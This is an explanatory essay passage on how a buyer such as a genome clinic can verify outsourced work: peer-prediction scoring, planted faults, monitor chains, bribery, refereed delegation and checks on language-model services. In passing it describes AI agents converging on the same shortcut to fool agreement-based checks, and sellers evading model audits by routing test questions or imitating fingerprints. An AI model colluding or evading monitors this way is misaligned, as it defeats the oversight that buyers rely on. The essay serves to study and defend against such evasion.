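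Better providers don't solve the problem either. Even if both were always right, honest work would earn 0.50 before counting its cost, the same as using the questionnaire. A clinic that knew the true rate of actionable variants might become suspicious if half its patients were flagged, but the providers could pick a rarer cue. If 5% of patients are actionable, flagging everyone whose file number ends in 00 to 04 earns 0.095, compared with 0.06 for honest work. The clinic couldn't rely on perfect agreement as a warning sign either. In the even-odds example, two providers who used the questionnaire but each changed one answer in ten at random would agree on 82% of patients, the same rate as honest providers.

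Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every scoring rule that uses only the reports, without knowledge of how the raters' findings are distributed. If a cue that takes no effort to observe produces the same pattern of agreement between raters as the real findings, the scoring rule receives the same numbers in both cases and must pay the same. Raters who use the cue avoid the work, so they all prefer it. Later work guarantees that no equilibrium pays more than honesty, but it avoids this problem only by assuming that each rater has a single source of information about each item.

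### How one biased expert can spoil agreement

Paying experts for matching reports can fail even without an easily observed cue. *Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (Pei and Strulovici, 2025) considers a chief executive who hires two experts to judge whether a contract is sound. She pays both a bonus if their reports match. If the bonus is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which both read the contract and tell the truth.

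Suppose there is also a tiny chance that expert A privately gains more from having the contract rejected than from earning the bonus. If so, A reports "flawed" whatever the contract says. Expert B is unbiased, but in some circumstances has reason to think that A is more likely than not to be biased. B is paid to match A, so in those circumstances B reports "flawed" without reading the contract. An unbiased A who thinks that B is probably in that position does the same, and so on. In Pei and Strulovici's construction, this reasoning extends to every possible circumstance, so nobody reads the contract in the only remaining equilibrium, however small the original chance of bias. This happens only if the experts' beliefs line up in a particular way, so the result shows what can go wrong but doesn't predict that it will.

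The repair makes the more likely answer the default and pays unequal bonuses. For the clinic, the default would be "normal", and it would treat a patient as actionable only if both providers said so. Mismatched reports would earn nothing, matching "normal" reports a small bonus, and matching "actionable" reports a much larger one. The large bonus makes working a provider's best choice as long as it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other is honest. Each further level of suspicion must therefore be less likely than the one before by a fixed factor, so a tiny chance of bias can spoil only a small share of cases. With a 5% rate of actionable patients and $55 of extra cost for genuine work, the small bonus must exceed about $58 and the large one must be at least $2,200 higher. The expected cost is about $168 per provider per patient. If some providers may also be unable to do the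 analysis, the repair needs a third message that lets a provider in effect admit a bias for a modest payment, which raises the expected cost to about $232.

These sums are affordable relative to a $200 fee, but the default rule is better suited to settling a contract than to guiding a patient's care. If each provider independently misses 10% of harmful variants, counting only the variants that both find would miss 19%.

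The repair guarantees that an honest equilibrium exists, but it doesn't rule out others. Pei and Strulovici prove that if experts care only about money and their pay depends only on messages chosen from a finite set, there is always another equilibrium in which nobody investigates. If A's answer doesn't depend on the genome, B can't earn more by reading the genome, however large the bonus.

### Hiding the cue and choosing different methods

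The clinic could withhold the questionnaire, which would probably help because providers who never talk to each other need an obvious cue to coordinate their answers. But this can't remove every cue. Gao and colleagues note that raters can turn any description of an item into an arbitrary answer by hashing it, which means running it through a function that returns a scrambled number. The size of a genome file would work just as well. Two AI agents built on the same language model might even choose the same shortcut without communicating.

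Withholding the questionnaire also has a medical drawback, because a patient's symptoms are legitimate evidence about which variants matter. The clinic could first ask for a report based only on the genome, then release the questionnaire and ask for a second report.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) proposes asking people for the low-effort answer along with their own. It assumes that people who put in effort know what less diligent people would say. A careful essay grader can report both her own mark and the mark that a glance at the grammar would suggest, so the scoring rule can treat the two kinds of information differently. A genome provider could similarly report both its finding and what the questionnaire alone implies.

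Paying for agreement also rewards shared mistakes, a weakness the clinic can address by choosing providers with different software and data sources. If both providers trust the same faulty ClinVar entry, both earn a point. Even honest providers therefore have a reason to use the same tools. In the even-odds example, a provider that improves its accuracy from 90% to 95% raises its score from 0.32 to 0.36, but it could earn 0.50 by adopting its partner's program and making the same errors. The clinic would have to insist on different methods and keep the providers from learning each other's identities, as Dasgupta and Ghosh assume. Even then, two providers with entirely different software can both leave it unused and answer from the questionnaire.

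### Adding a few expert-checked cases

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that any chance, however small, of being paired with a trusted honest rater makes honest work essentially the only equilibrium. The result assumes that lazy raters have no shared cue. Providers who always answer "normal" score zero, so even a small chance of earning something is enough to make honest work worthwhile. Providers who only read the questionnaire already score 0.50, so they have much more to lose by switching to honest work.

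Gao and colleagues therefore compare two ways of using a trusted expert. In both, the clinic scores a random share of reports against the expert's. It then either scores the rest against the other provider's reports or pays a flat fee for them. The researchers prove that, for every peer-prediction rule they examine, the flat fee needs no more expert checks than scoring providers against each other. The flat fee also gives a stronger guarantee, because honest work is a provider's best choice whatever the other provider does.

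The running example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that the expert is right 90% of the time, and use the scores from the table. Under a flat fee, honest work pays when

share checked × (0.32 − 0.08) × dollars per point ≥ $55.

With agreement pay, the share must be high enough for two honest providers to earn more than two questionnaire readers.

| Dollars per point | Flat fee plus checks | Agreement pay plus checks |
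|---|---|---|
| $300 | 76% | 87% |
| $1,000 | 23% | 56% |
| $3,000 | 8% | 47% |

The clinic can make the flat-fee share as small as it likes by raising the stakes, but the agreement-pay share never falls below 43%, because higher stakes also reward the questionnaire readers on every unchecked report. The limits on penalties still apply. At $3,000 per point, an honest provider would lose $3,000 on about 9% of its checks because it or the expert made a mistake. Gao and colleagues also assume that payment costs nothing, since they have grades and points in mind. Two of them had earlier helped build a flat-reward system with teaching assistants as the experts, and they report that it worked well over three years of a large class.

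Peer scoring can still make a few expert checks go further if it runs in only one direction. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and others that arranges students in layers. Teachers check the top layer, and students in each lower layer earn marks for agreeing with the layer above. The clinic could pay provider A based on expert checks and score provider B against A. B then has an honest partner, so B earns 0.32 by analysing the genome and only 0.08 by using the questionnaire. A gains nothing by coordinating with B. Both providers must know their place in the order, and B must trust that the checks on A are real.

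## Theories of who checks the checker

Spot checks and expert-checked cases work only if somebody does the checking, and the clinic can't see whether anyone does. A checker paid a flat fee can save time by approving every report unread. A second checker hired to review the first one's verdicts can do the same, and so can a third.

The economists Alchian and Demsetz (1972) asked what would stop a monitor, hired to keep a firm's workers from shirking, from shirking too. They proposed making the monitor the owner, who keeps whatever is left after paying the workers and so loses money by monitoring carelessly. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, objects that an owner who pays the wages can save money by understating how much the workers did. Ownership also helps only if bad work lowers profits. A company that sells genome reports earns more by selling template reports as long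 as its customers can't tell the difference.

Leonid Hurwicz suggested in his 2007 Nobel lecture that the chain of monitors could be closed into a circle, in which B monitors A, C monitors B's monitoring, and A monitors C's. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, notes that Hurwicz did not analyse the circle formally and left out the possibility that monitors bribe one another.

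### Planted faults

Rahman's own answer, published in 2012, starts with the example of a restaurant. Ann, the owner, is too busy to check the till herself, so Bob is supposed to compare it with the bills every night and report any mismatch. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob reports one without counting, and a bonus for reporting no mismatch fails in the same way. If she pays him the same whatever he says, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count the money.

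Ann therefore sometimes secretly takes money from the till. If she has taken some, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch; otherwise, she pays him only if he reports none. Bob can't know which answer will earn his wage unless he counts.

Planted faults also give a checker something to find when every provider is honest, so he has a reason to keep looking.

A clinic can plant faults without knowing any genomics. It can take patient A's report, change the name and date to patient B's, and send it to the checker along with B's genome file. The main drawback is that this takes up the checker's time, provided the clinic removes the planted report before a doctor acts on it.

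Suppose that 5% of the reports the checker receives are planted templates, that reading a report properly costs him $10 of effort, and that a careful reading catches 90% of templates. Reading then pays better than approving everything unread if

0.05 × 0.90 × reward ≥ $10,

so the clinic must pay at least $222 per catch. This averages only $10 per report, and the average stays the same when plants are rarer, but the individual payments grow.

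| Share of reports planted | Smallest reward per catch | Smallest reward if the checker recognises half the plants at a glance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $56 | $125 |
| 5% | $222 | $500 |
| 1% | $1,111 | $2,500 |

A checker might recognise planted reports because the clinic always adapts the same old report. He can then flag those and approve the rest unread, so careful reading earns him a reward on only a further 40% of the planted reports. If he can recognise 90% of them at a glance, no reward is large enough to persuade him to read the rest carefully.

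Planted errors also have to resemble the cheating the clinic is worried about. A checker who earns $222 for catching crude swaps can compare only the drug results with the file and miss that a provider pasted in the disease section.

A reward for catches alone also pays a checker who flags every report without reading any. He collects $222 on 5% of them, or about $11 per report, so the contract must penalize false alarms. Ann withholds Bob's pay when he reports a mismatch on a night when she took nothing. But if a waiter stole from the till that night, Bob loses his pay for telling the truth. Rahman's formal model avoids this problem because the contract gives the worker no reason to shirk unless the owner asks him to, but a clinic can't count on that.

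The clinic can avoid this problem by fining the checker only when he flags a report it knows is genuine, such as one it commissioned from a laboratory whose work it watched. Suppose these make up another 5% of the reports, and a careful checker wrongly flags 5% of genuine work. A reward of about $235 per catch and an equal fine per false alarm are then just enough to make careful reading as profitable as approving everything or flagging everything. If the checker can't pay fines, the clinic can instead pay him $235 for each known genuine report he passes, which raises the expected cost from $10 to about $22 per report. Rahman's formula likewise pays the monitor twice what the effort costs.

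The checker's pay doesn't depend on his flags on the other reports. He still has a reason to flag the templates he finds there, because he can't tell a provider's template from a planted one.

That reason disappears if the list of plants leaks. In Rahman's formal version, the owner sometimes secretly tells a worker to slack off, so the worker knows about the test and could warn the monitor. Rahman shows that suitable payments can remove the worker's motive to give this information away, but they can't stop the monitor from buying it. If a clinic makes the plants itself, the provider doesn't know which reports are planted, but the employee who prepares them could still sell the list. The clinic would also save $222 by denying a catch, so it needs a way to prove afterwards which reports it planted, such as a sealed list left with a third party beforehand.

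The contract doesn't rule out every shortcut by the checker, and Rahman argues that it doesn't have to. Suppose a checker finds a quick way of reading that flags the same reports as the slow way, whatever the provider does. The clinic can't detect this shortcut but doesn't need to prevent it, because it still exposes templates. If a shortcut changes the pattern of flags, the difference shows up on the planted reports, and large enough payments can discourage it. In the model, a single checker is therefore enough to end the regress, though the proof puts no limit on the size of the payments.

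Many organisations already use planted tests. Airport security services project images of bombs onto their inspectors' X-ray screens, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether they hand them in. Some computing networks insert deliberate errors for the same purpose. Strulovici thinks the approach suits repeated tasks in which the buyer can fake a violation cheaply, keep her promises and rule out collusion. It is much less useful for a single question, such as whether one particular athlete took a banned drug.

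### Evidence that runs out

Strulovici uses the example of an athlete's blood tests to show how checking can fail completely. A laboratory tests one blood sample, and if the result is positive, a second laboratory tests the only other sample. Each test uses up its sample and costs money. Neither laboratory cares about the truth for its own sake.

No blood remains after the second test, so nobody can contradict the second laboratory. If it gains from incriminating or clearing the athlete, it can do so whatever the sample contains. If it has no preference, it saves money by not running the test. Either way, its report doesn't depend on what the blood contains. The first laboratory can foresee that nothing later will depend on what its own sample contained, so it has no reason to run its test either.

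Adding samples doesn't help. Even with 1,000 samples, a laboratory would test honestly only if a later one might do so too, and that one would need another after it. Honest testing would therefore sometimes have to continue until the samples had nearly run out. It fails at that point for the reason just given, so it also fails one step earlier, and so on back to the first laboratory. As a result, no laboratory tests any of the samples.

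Strulovici proves that no system of rewards and punishments can ensure honest checking if everyone knows an upper limit on the number of samples. Even without a known limit, honest checking fails if the chance that more evidence remains falls too quickly.

Reading a mathematical proof doesn't use it up, so economists would call it reproducible evidence. Another reader could always check it, which means no checker is safe from contradiction. Strulovici shows that payments can then motivate checkers to do the work, if each payment depends on how surprising the checker's report was and on whether later reports support it.

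For example, suppose that checkers examine the same genome file one after another to determine whether it contains a harmful variant, and that the chance it does is 50%. Each checker who does the work is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the clinic stops once one answer is three reports ahead. The first checker's report will match the final verdict 81% of the time if she does the work and 53% of the time if she guesses. If the work costs her $10, the clinic must pay her at least $36 more for a match than for a mismatch to make the work worth doing.

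Later checkers need different terms. If "harmful" is already two reports ahead, the next checker could agree without reading the file and close the case, so the clinic pays nothing for agreement then. It pays about $303 for a dissenting report that the final verdict supports and charges about $19 for one that the verdict contradicts. At these rates, dissenting without reading the file earns nothing on average, and reading it and reporting honestly just covers the $10, so slightly larger sums make honest work the better choice.

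A stored genome file is reproducible evidence too, since any number of checkers can read it. The clinic should insist on receiving the file as well as the report, because a provider with the only copy can delete it. A tumour sample that is destroyed by sequencing is more like the athlete's blood. Later checkers can reread the file, but they may have no tissue left to confirm that it came from that tumour. Inherited variants cause less trouble, because the patient can usually give another blood sample.

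Laboratories can copy DNA to increase the supply, but the copies keep any flaws in the original sample. Strulovici gives the example of DNA found at 40 crime scenes in Germany, Austria and France over fifteen years, which was thought to be a serial killer's but came from a woman who worked in the factory that made the cotton swabs used to take the samples.

The impossibility result is probably less bleak in practice than it sounds. It assumes that everybody knows the laboratories don't care about the truth, that the facts never come out otherwise, and that the laboratories report in turn. If the second laboratory has even a small chance of being honest, its report contains some information, and a sponsor can base the first laboratory's pay on it. The stakes must rise as that chance falls, so a one-in-ten chance requires roughly ten times the stakes. The laboratories could also test their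 samples at the same time and earn more if they agree. But this brings back the problem of blind agreement found in peer prediction, and the person who collects the reports may have a preferred answer.

### Building outwards from what the buyer knows

A buyer who can't judge a genome report usually still knows a little. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026) work out how she can use that knowledge to check one person, then use that person's work to check the next.

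They place tasks along a line. Each task has a hidden answer, A or B, and the two are equally likely. The buyer knows the answer at one end of the line, where her own expertise lies. Neighbouring tasks tend to have the same answer, and the chance that two tasks a distance *d* apart do so is

½ + ½e^(−λ*d*),

where λ sets how quickly the connection fades. At distance zero the answers always agree. Far away, agreement is a coin toss.

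Suppose that the buyer pays an agent a bonus *w* whenever his answer matches his checker's, and that doing the work costs him *c*. If he works, he matches with the probability above. If he makes up an answer, he matches half the time. Working is worthwhile if

½(1 + e^(−λ*d*))*w* − *c* ≥ ½*w*,

which means that *w* must be at least 2*c*e^(λ*d*). The buyer pays this bonus only when the answers match, so her expected cost is

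½(1 + e^(−λ*d*)) × 2*c*e^(λ*d*) = *c*(1 + e^(λ*d*)).

An agent in the same place as his checker costs 2*c*, and the cost rises exponentially with the distance between them. The table compares two ways of checking three agents whose work costs them $10 each.

| Distance from the buyer (λ*d*) | Buyer checks each agent directly | Each agent answers to the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $37 | $37 |
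| 2 | $84 | $37 |
| 3 | $211 | $37 |
| **Total** | **$332** | **$112** |

The chain is cheaper even if the buyer has no use for the first two agents' work. She pays $112 for all three, compared with $211 for checking the farthest one herself. An intermediary isn't worth hiring over short distances. Placing one halfway saves money only if λ*d* is above about 1.76, meaning an honest agent's answers would match the buyer's less than 59% of the time.

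The chain also prevents the agents from shirking together. The first agent's pay depends on what the buyer knows, so working is his best choice whatever the others do. The second agent can infer this, so he knows he will face an honest comparison and works too. The same reasoning applies to the third. Ichihashi and colleagues prove that a chain like this, with bonuses just above the minimum, is the cheapest way to make work the only outcome rational agents could reach.

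Letting neighbouring agents check each other costs less but is riskier. With only the first two agents, the buyer could make the first agent's bonus depend on both her own answer and the second agent's. This cuts the expected cost from $74 to $63. But if the second agent stops working, the first agent's bonus no longer covers his effort, and if the first stops, the second can match him only by luck. There is then also an equilibrium in which both agents shirk.

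A chain costs more the further a task is from what the buyer already understands, so she has a reason to choose familiar tasks even when she would learn more from others. Assigning tasks secretly and at random can reduce this incentive. In the paper's two-agent example, the buyer nearly always gives the agents different tasks and pays no bonus. Occasionally she gives both the same task, checks one agent against her own knowledge, and pays the other a large bonus for matching him. If this happens 2% of the time and the work costs $10, the bonus has to be about $2,000. An agent on his usual task can never rule out the rare case, so he works every time, and the buyer pays little more than $20 on average. Regulators have tried a related approach with auditors, assigning them at random and rechecking some of their work.

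The model may not fit a genome report well. Ichihashi and colleagues have in mind software engineers who work on related code and researchers who run similar experiments. A variant in one gene usually gives no clue to the variants in another, so the clinic would have to look for places where two jobs overlap, such as a drug result that it can compare with a blood test. The model also assumes that both answers are equally common. When 95% of patients are normal, an agent who always answers "normal" will match an honest checker far more than half the time.

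### When the provider bribes the checker

Bribes can undermine most of these arrangements. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) considers a chain in which each monitor investigates an accusation made by the previous one and can take a bribe to hide what he finds.

The reward for exposing someone must be at least as large as the fine that person would pay, or both sides gain if the person bribes the monitor to keep quiet. But a large reward also tempts monitors to invent accusations, so the fine for a false accusation, multiplied by the chance of exposure, must be at least as large as the reward. Since investigations sometimes fail, the fine itself has to be larger than the reward. The reward for the next monitor, who checks the first, must then match this larger fine.

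The sums therefore grow at every step. If a false accuser has an 80% chance of being caught, each fine must be 1.25 times the reward. A chain that starts with a $200 fine needs a reward of more than $17,000 twenty steps later. Few cases would get that far, but a monitor at the point where the money runs out has no reason to be honest, so the one before him has no reason either. Strulovici proves that honest investigation free of bribes is impossible if rewards have any upper limit. He also doubts that Hurwicz's circle would do better, because each monitor in it has some indirect power over the person who monitors him.

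A single checker is easier to protect if the clinic has another way to discover false approvals. Ortner and Chassang (2017) study this case in *Making Corruption Harder*. To apply their result to the clinic, suppose that a template saves the provider $55 and that the provider loses $200 if the checker reports it. The clinic pays the checker a premium above the going rate, discovers 10% of false approvals, for example through random rechecks, and takes the premium away if it catches him. With a premium of $550, he loses $55 on average by approving a template, so he will refuse any smaller bribe. The provider then has nothing to gain from cheating, but the clinic is paying $550 to protect a $200 report.

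Keeping the premium secret makes this much cheaper. Suppose the clinic pays the $550 to 27.5% of its checkers, chosen at random, and nothing extra to the rest. A small bribe usually works, but it carries a 27.5% risk of losing $200, an expected loss of $55 that cancels the $55 gain. A bribe large enough to win over every checker costs the full $55. The average premium falls to about $151, and the best mix of many pay levels lowers it to about $84.

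New York police created a similar uncertainty in Operation Ampscam by posing as electrical inspectors and arresting contractors who tried to bribe them.

Ortner and Chassang show that paying checkers secret, random premiums can make matters worse when checkers already differ in how reluctant they are to take bribes. Whether it does depends on how that reluctance varies among them. The method also fails if checkers can prove to the provider what they earn.

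Replacing the checker periodically may also help. *Monitoring with career concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2022) presents a model in which long-serving monitors accept bribes to hide evidence, and term limits make the people they monitor less inclined to shirk.

### When the provider threatens the checker

A provider can also keep a checker quiet by threatening to sue him or damage his career. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, point out that the obvious policy of investigating when, and only when, the checker complains makes such threats easy to make. The provider can threaten severe retaliation after any investigation. The checker then stays silent, so no investigation takes place and the provider never has to carry out the threat.

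Their remedy is to investigate some providers even when no one has complained, so that a checker who did complain can plausibly deny it. For the threat of retaliation to keep deterring complaints, the provider must then retaliate even against checkers who kept quiet, which harms the provider too.

With the payoffs in the paper's illustration, threats are worth making only if a complaint makes an investigation more than about 9.7 times as likely. The best policy is to investigate half of the cases with a complaint and about 5% of those without one. Investigating every complaint would be wasteful because investigating half is enough to deter the cheating, and the buyer would also have to investigate twice as many cases without a complaint to keep the same ratio.

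A clinic that already re-examines a random share of approved reports protects its checker this way at no extra cost, as long as the provider can't tell a routine re-examination from one that followed a flag.

Threats also make a checker's silence hard to interpret. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite a study of eBay, where fear of retaliation helped make 99.1% of feedback positive. They suggest giving checkers enough cover that complaints start to arrive, then raising both rates of investigation while keeping the ratio between them fixed. Checkers then change what they report only if providers change how they behave, so a change in the number of complaints is evidence that some providers have stopped cheating, even if some checkers enjoy making trouble for honest ones. If the buyer also changes the ratio, such checkers can make complaints fall while cheating rises.

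A clinic whose checker never flags anything can learn more by planting a few template reports under the provider's name. If the checker passes them all, he is either not reading the reports or afraid to say what he found.

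## Protocols that prove a computation was run

Ordinary software does much of a genome analysis, and a clinic can check that a program ran on a file without understanding the result. When this check takes little computing, the clinic depends much less on a checker's skill or honesty. Running the program again and comparing the outputs takes as much computing as the original job, so computer scientists have looked for ways to verify a long computation by redoing only a tiny part of it.

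### Searching two records for the first difference

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) presents refereed delegation, in which the buyer gives the same job to two or more providers. Honest runs of the same program on the same file pass through the same states, so if two providers report different results, their records must differ at some step. The buyer only has to find the first step where they differ and redo it.

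Suppose the clinic sends a file and a named version of a program to providers A and B, and the analysis takes a million steps. After each step, each provider hashes everything in the program's memory into a short string. Finding two sets of data with the same hash is practically impossible. The provider then hashes the strings in pairs, and the results in pairs, until one string is left. Sending that string to the clinic commits the provider to its whole record. The provider can later reveal any entry and prove its place in the record, but can't change an entry.

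If A and B send the same string, the clinic accepts the result. If not, it searches by halves:

1. Both records start from the clinic's own file, so they agree at step 0, and they disagree at step 1,000,000. The clinic asks both providers for their entry at step 500,000.
2. Those entries match, so the first difference comes later. The entries at step 750,000 differ, so it comes earlier than that.
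3. Each question halves the remaining stretch. After 20 questions one step is left, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. A and B agree on the state after step 702,114 and disagree after step 702,115.
4. The clinic obtains the agreed state from either provider, checks it against its hash, and runs step 702,115 itself. A provider whose record shows anything else loses.

The disputed step might only compare two numbers, so the clinic can settle it without knowing genomics. Finding that step among a billion would take 30 questions.

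The clinic is certain to get the right output if at least one provider is honest, even if nine others lie. If every provider is dishonest, it can accept a wrong output. For example, two providers that submit the same false record never trigger a search.

The commitment to a full record also prevents sabotage when there are many providers. Without it, participants can lie during the search, according to *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022). A saboteur could report the right result and then lose on purpose by giving false answers, which would discredit everyone who had reported the same result.

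Recording every step takes a lot of resources, so practical versions start by recording only some of them. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to neural networks. When training a model, each provider saves only occasional checkpoints. If two providers disagree, they rerun the stretch where their records begin to differ and save more frequent checkpoints, until they narrow the dispute to one training step and then to one mathematical operation within it. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the providers repeat less than 6% of the training. The buyer checks only the disputed operation, which needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that the model does.

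The method is already in commercial use. *Verde* lists Arbitrum and Optimism, two systems that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, among its descendants.

### Providers who are only self-interested

A clinic may not know of any provider that would be honest regardless of incentives. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) drops the assumption that such a provider exists and looks for an equilibrium in which two self-interested providers both do the computation.

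In refereed delegation, a provider that does the work while its partner cheats can prove that it is right, so the clinic can reward it for winning the dispute and exposing the partner. The clinic can't do this with peer prediction, which pays providers for agreeing and gives an honest one no way to prove that it is right.

The size of the reward depends on whether the clinic compares the providers' reports or their committed records. Suppose genuine work costs $55 more than a template, 5% of patients have an actionable variant, and both providers plan to send "all normal". If one provider runs the program instead, its report will differ from the other's for one patient in 20, so a reward based on reports must exceed $1,100. The committed records will differ for every patient, because the other provider never ran the program, so a reward based on them only has to exceed $55. The clinic has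 to collect both commitments before it shows either, so that neither provider can copy the other's.

Hiring two providers for every job still doubles the bill. Some computing networks instead have one provider do the job and let anyone else rerun it and challenge the result. This leads to the verifier's dilemma, a version of the inspection game in which looking for errors doesn't pay when they are rare. If rerunning a job costs $2 and exposing an error pays $500, self-interested participants have no reason to check until about one job in 250 is wrong. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) rejects the assumption that such a network has at least one honest participant, because a network of purely self-interested participants may have none.

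The network can fix this by inserting deliberate errors, the computing counterpart of planted faults. If it makes providers submit a wrong answer in 1% of jobs, a lone checker earns $5 on average for $2 of work. Checkers who find the same error may have to share the reward, so attracting several checkers requires more errors or larger rewards. The network can require the provider to seal the correct answer beforehand, so that the customer still gets it.

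### Paying according to one random sample

In *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012), the buyer needs only one provider and never verifies its answer. She pays the provider according to a scoring rule, like those used in peer prediction, but scores the answer against a random sample that she computes herself.

Their main example counts how many combinations of inputs make a logical formula true. A genome version might ask how many of the four million variants in a file meet a rule that a program can apply to one variant at a time. The provider reports a share *p*. The clinic then picks one variant at random and applies the rule to it. If the variant meets the rule, the clinic pays

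2*p* − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² + 1

units of money, and if it doesn't, the clinic puts 1 − *p* in place of the first *p*. When the true share is 30%, reporting 30% earns 1.58 units on average and reporting 40% earns 1.56. In general, a wrong report loses twice the square of its error, so the truth always pays best.

The provider does no extra work, and the clinic applies the rule once. But the theory assumes the provider has unlimited computing power, so even a minute gain is enough to make it answer correctly. A real provider has to pay for the computation. If exactly one of the four million variants meets the rule, a provider that answers "none" loses about a tenth of a trillionth of a unit. To make $55 of work worthwhile, the clinic would have to set the unit at about $440 trillion, which makes the original scheme useless for finding one rare variant. Later papers, including *Efficient Rational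 Proofs with Strong Utility Gap Guarantees*, have sought payment schemes with larger penalties for wrong answers.

### Language models that do not repeat themselves

Rerunning a program and searching two records both work only if honest runs match exactly. Runs of a language model often differ, even when the software always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same model, under that setting, answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, and the outputs never matched exactly.

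Rounding is the main reason that rerunning a model can give a different output. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, the total rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests they are handling. A tiny difference in a sum can change one token, and every later token depends on that one.

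One solution is to fix the order of the arithmetic, as the software library that accompanies *Verde* does across different graphics processors. This added 98% to the running time of a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For a 1-billion-parameter model, it added 58% on one processor and 218% on an older one. On a fixed setup, *CoRun* (2026) keeps other requests from changing a model's output. Each of three models gave the same outputs for 32 prompts whether it handled them separately or together, but the test covered at most eight tokens per prompt.

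Karvonen and colleagues' method tolerates small differences instead. A model assigns a score to every possible next token. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest result. If the clinic knows the seed, the number used to generate the noise, it can recompute the noise and see which token an honest run would have picked. Over 98% of tokens match, and the rest are usually near ties in score. The clinic can check the finished text in one pass through its own copy of the model, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the text. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a cheaper version compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

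Fixing the seed in advance also makes template reuse detectable. Some verification methods ask the provider for a summary of the model's internal calculations while it processed the text. A provider could write the text any way it liked, or reuse an earlier patient's report, then run it through the right model and submit a correct summary. With the seed fixed in advance, the reused report would contain many tokens that the model would not have picked.

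One different token can lead an AI agent to run a different command and produce a different analysis. The clinic could work from the agent's recorded text instead of comparing two whole runs. It would use the seed to check that the model wrote the text, then rerun the recorded commands as ordinary programs.

### Services that bill for one model and run another

These checks work only if the provider discloses a seed or a record. Otherwise, the buyer can examine only the text, and some sellers appear to take advantage of this.

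In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited unofficial resellers of access to well-known AI models. They found 17 resellers in the code of 187 research papers and tested eight models from each of three popular resellers. They identified each model by fingerprinting, which compares its answers to set questions with the answers of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the fingerprint pointed to a different model from the one advertised. For example, two resellers advertising GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

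A fingerprint mismatch suggests substitution but doesn't prove it. In a test with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, a rate that would produce about one false alarm among 24 such services. A match doesn't provide much reassurance either. Gemini-2.5-flash matched its official fingerprint at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. The audit could not establish why. Conversely, a small model that seemed to have replaced GPT-4o-mini scored within two points of it on a set of hard science questions, so a buyer who tested only those questions would probably not have noticed.

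Sellers can make detection harder by using a substitute model for only some of the answers, or by recognising test questions and sending those to the real model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

It is becoming easier to catch a service that substitutes another model for only some of its answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores each answer by how unlikely it is under the claimed model. Honest services use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the audit adjusts for that shift before counting the answers that still stand out. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in service charges. At each of 26 honest services, at most 6.9% of audits raised a false alarm. When a service replaced one answer in ten, the audit caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16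 combinations of model and settings. In one of the other three, the seller used the previous release of the same model and the audit never caught it. The method also needs a copy of the claimed model, so it can't check most of the leading commercial models.

Even with a perfect audit of this kind, the clinic would learn only which model wrote the report. It would not learn whether the model had adapted a template, which an expensive model can do as easily as a cheap one.

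### Signed hardware reports and cryptographic proofs

A provider willing to cooperate can use a processor with a secure area that its operator cannot alter. The processor hashes the software and model loaded into that area and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The clinic compares the signed hash, called an attestation, with a published one. This check doesn't require rerunning the model, so it works even though the model would answer differently next time.

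Confidential computing reduces output only slightly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1–3% on a recent processor, though standard software lost 30–40% until they configured it properly. On the previous generation, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a loss of 4–8%. But the clinic has to trust the manufacturer, and a flaw in the hardware or a stolen key could let a provider forge attestations. Someone also has to inspect the software behind the published hash, because an attestation is worth very little if nobody has read the program.

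A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the manufacturer. The provider turns the whole computation into a mathematical statement and produces a short proof of it, which the clinic can check in seconds. Arun and colleagues estimate that making the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) timed one such system at 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token text, on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. These times are for a single pass over a text. Proving every new token separately would be far slower, and Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer.

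Anchuri and colleagues propose a weaker check that takes much less computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in the model's calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds. The clinic then traces a random path from the output back to the input and recalculates only the values along it. Checking isolated values would often miss a substitute model, because two models can behave almost identically in their early layers. The path includes the later layers, where they differ most. The check is meant to catch a provider that runs a noticeably different model. A provider might instead forge a record that fits the right model, and the experiments show only that several natural ways of doing this fail.

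| Method | What the clinic has to trust | Added cost | If the model doesn't repeat itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | Its own computer | Up to the cost of the job | Needs a shared seed and some tolerance |
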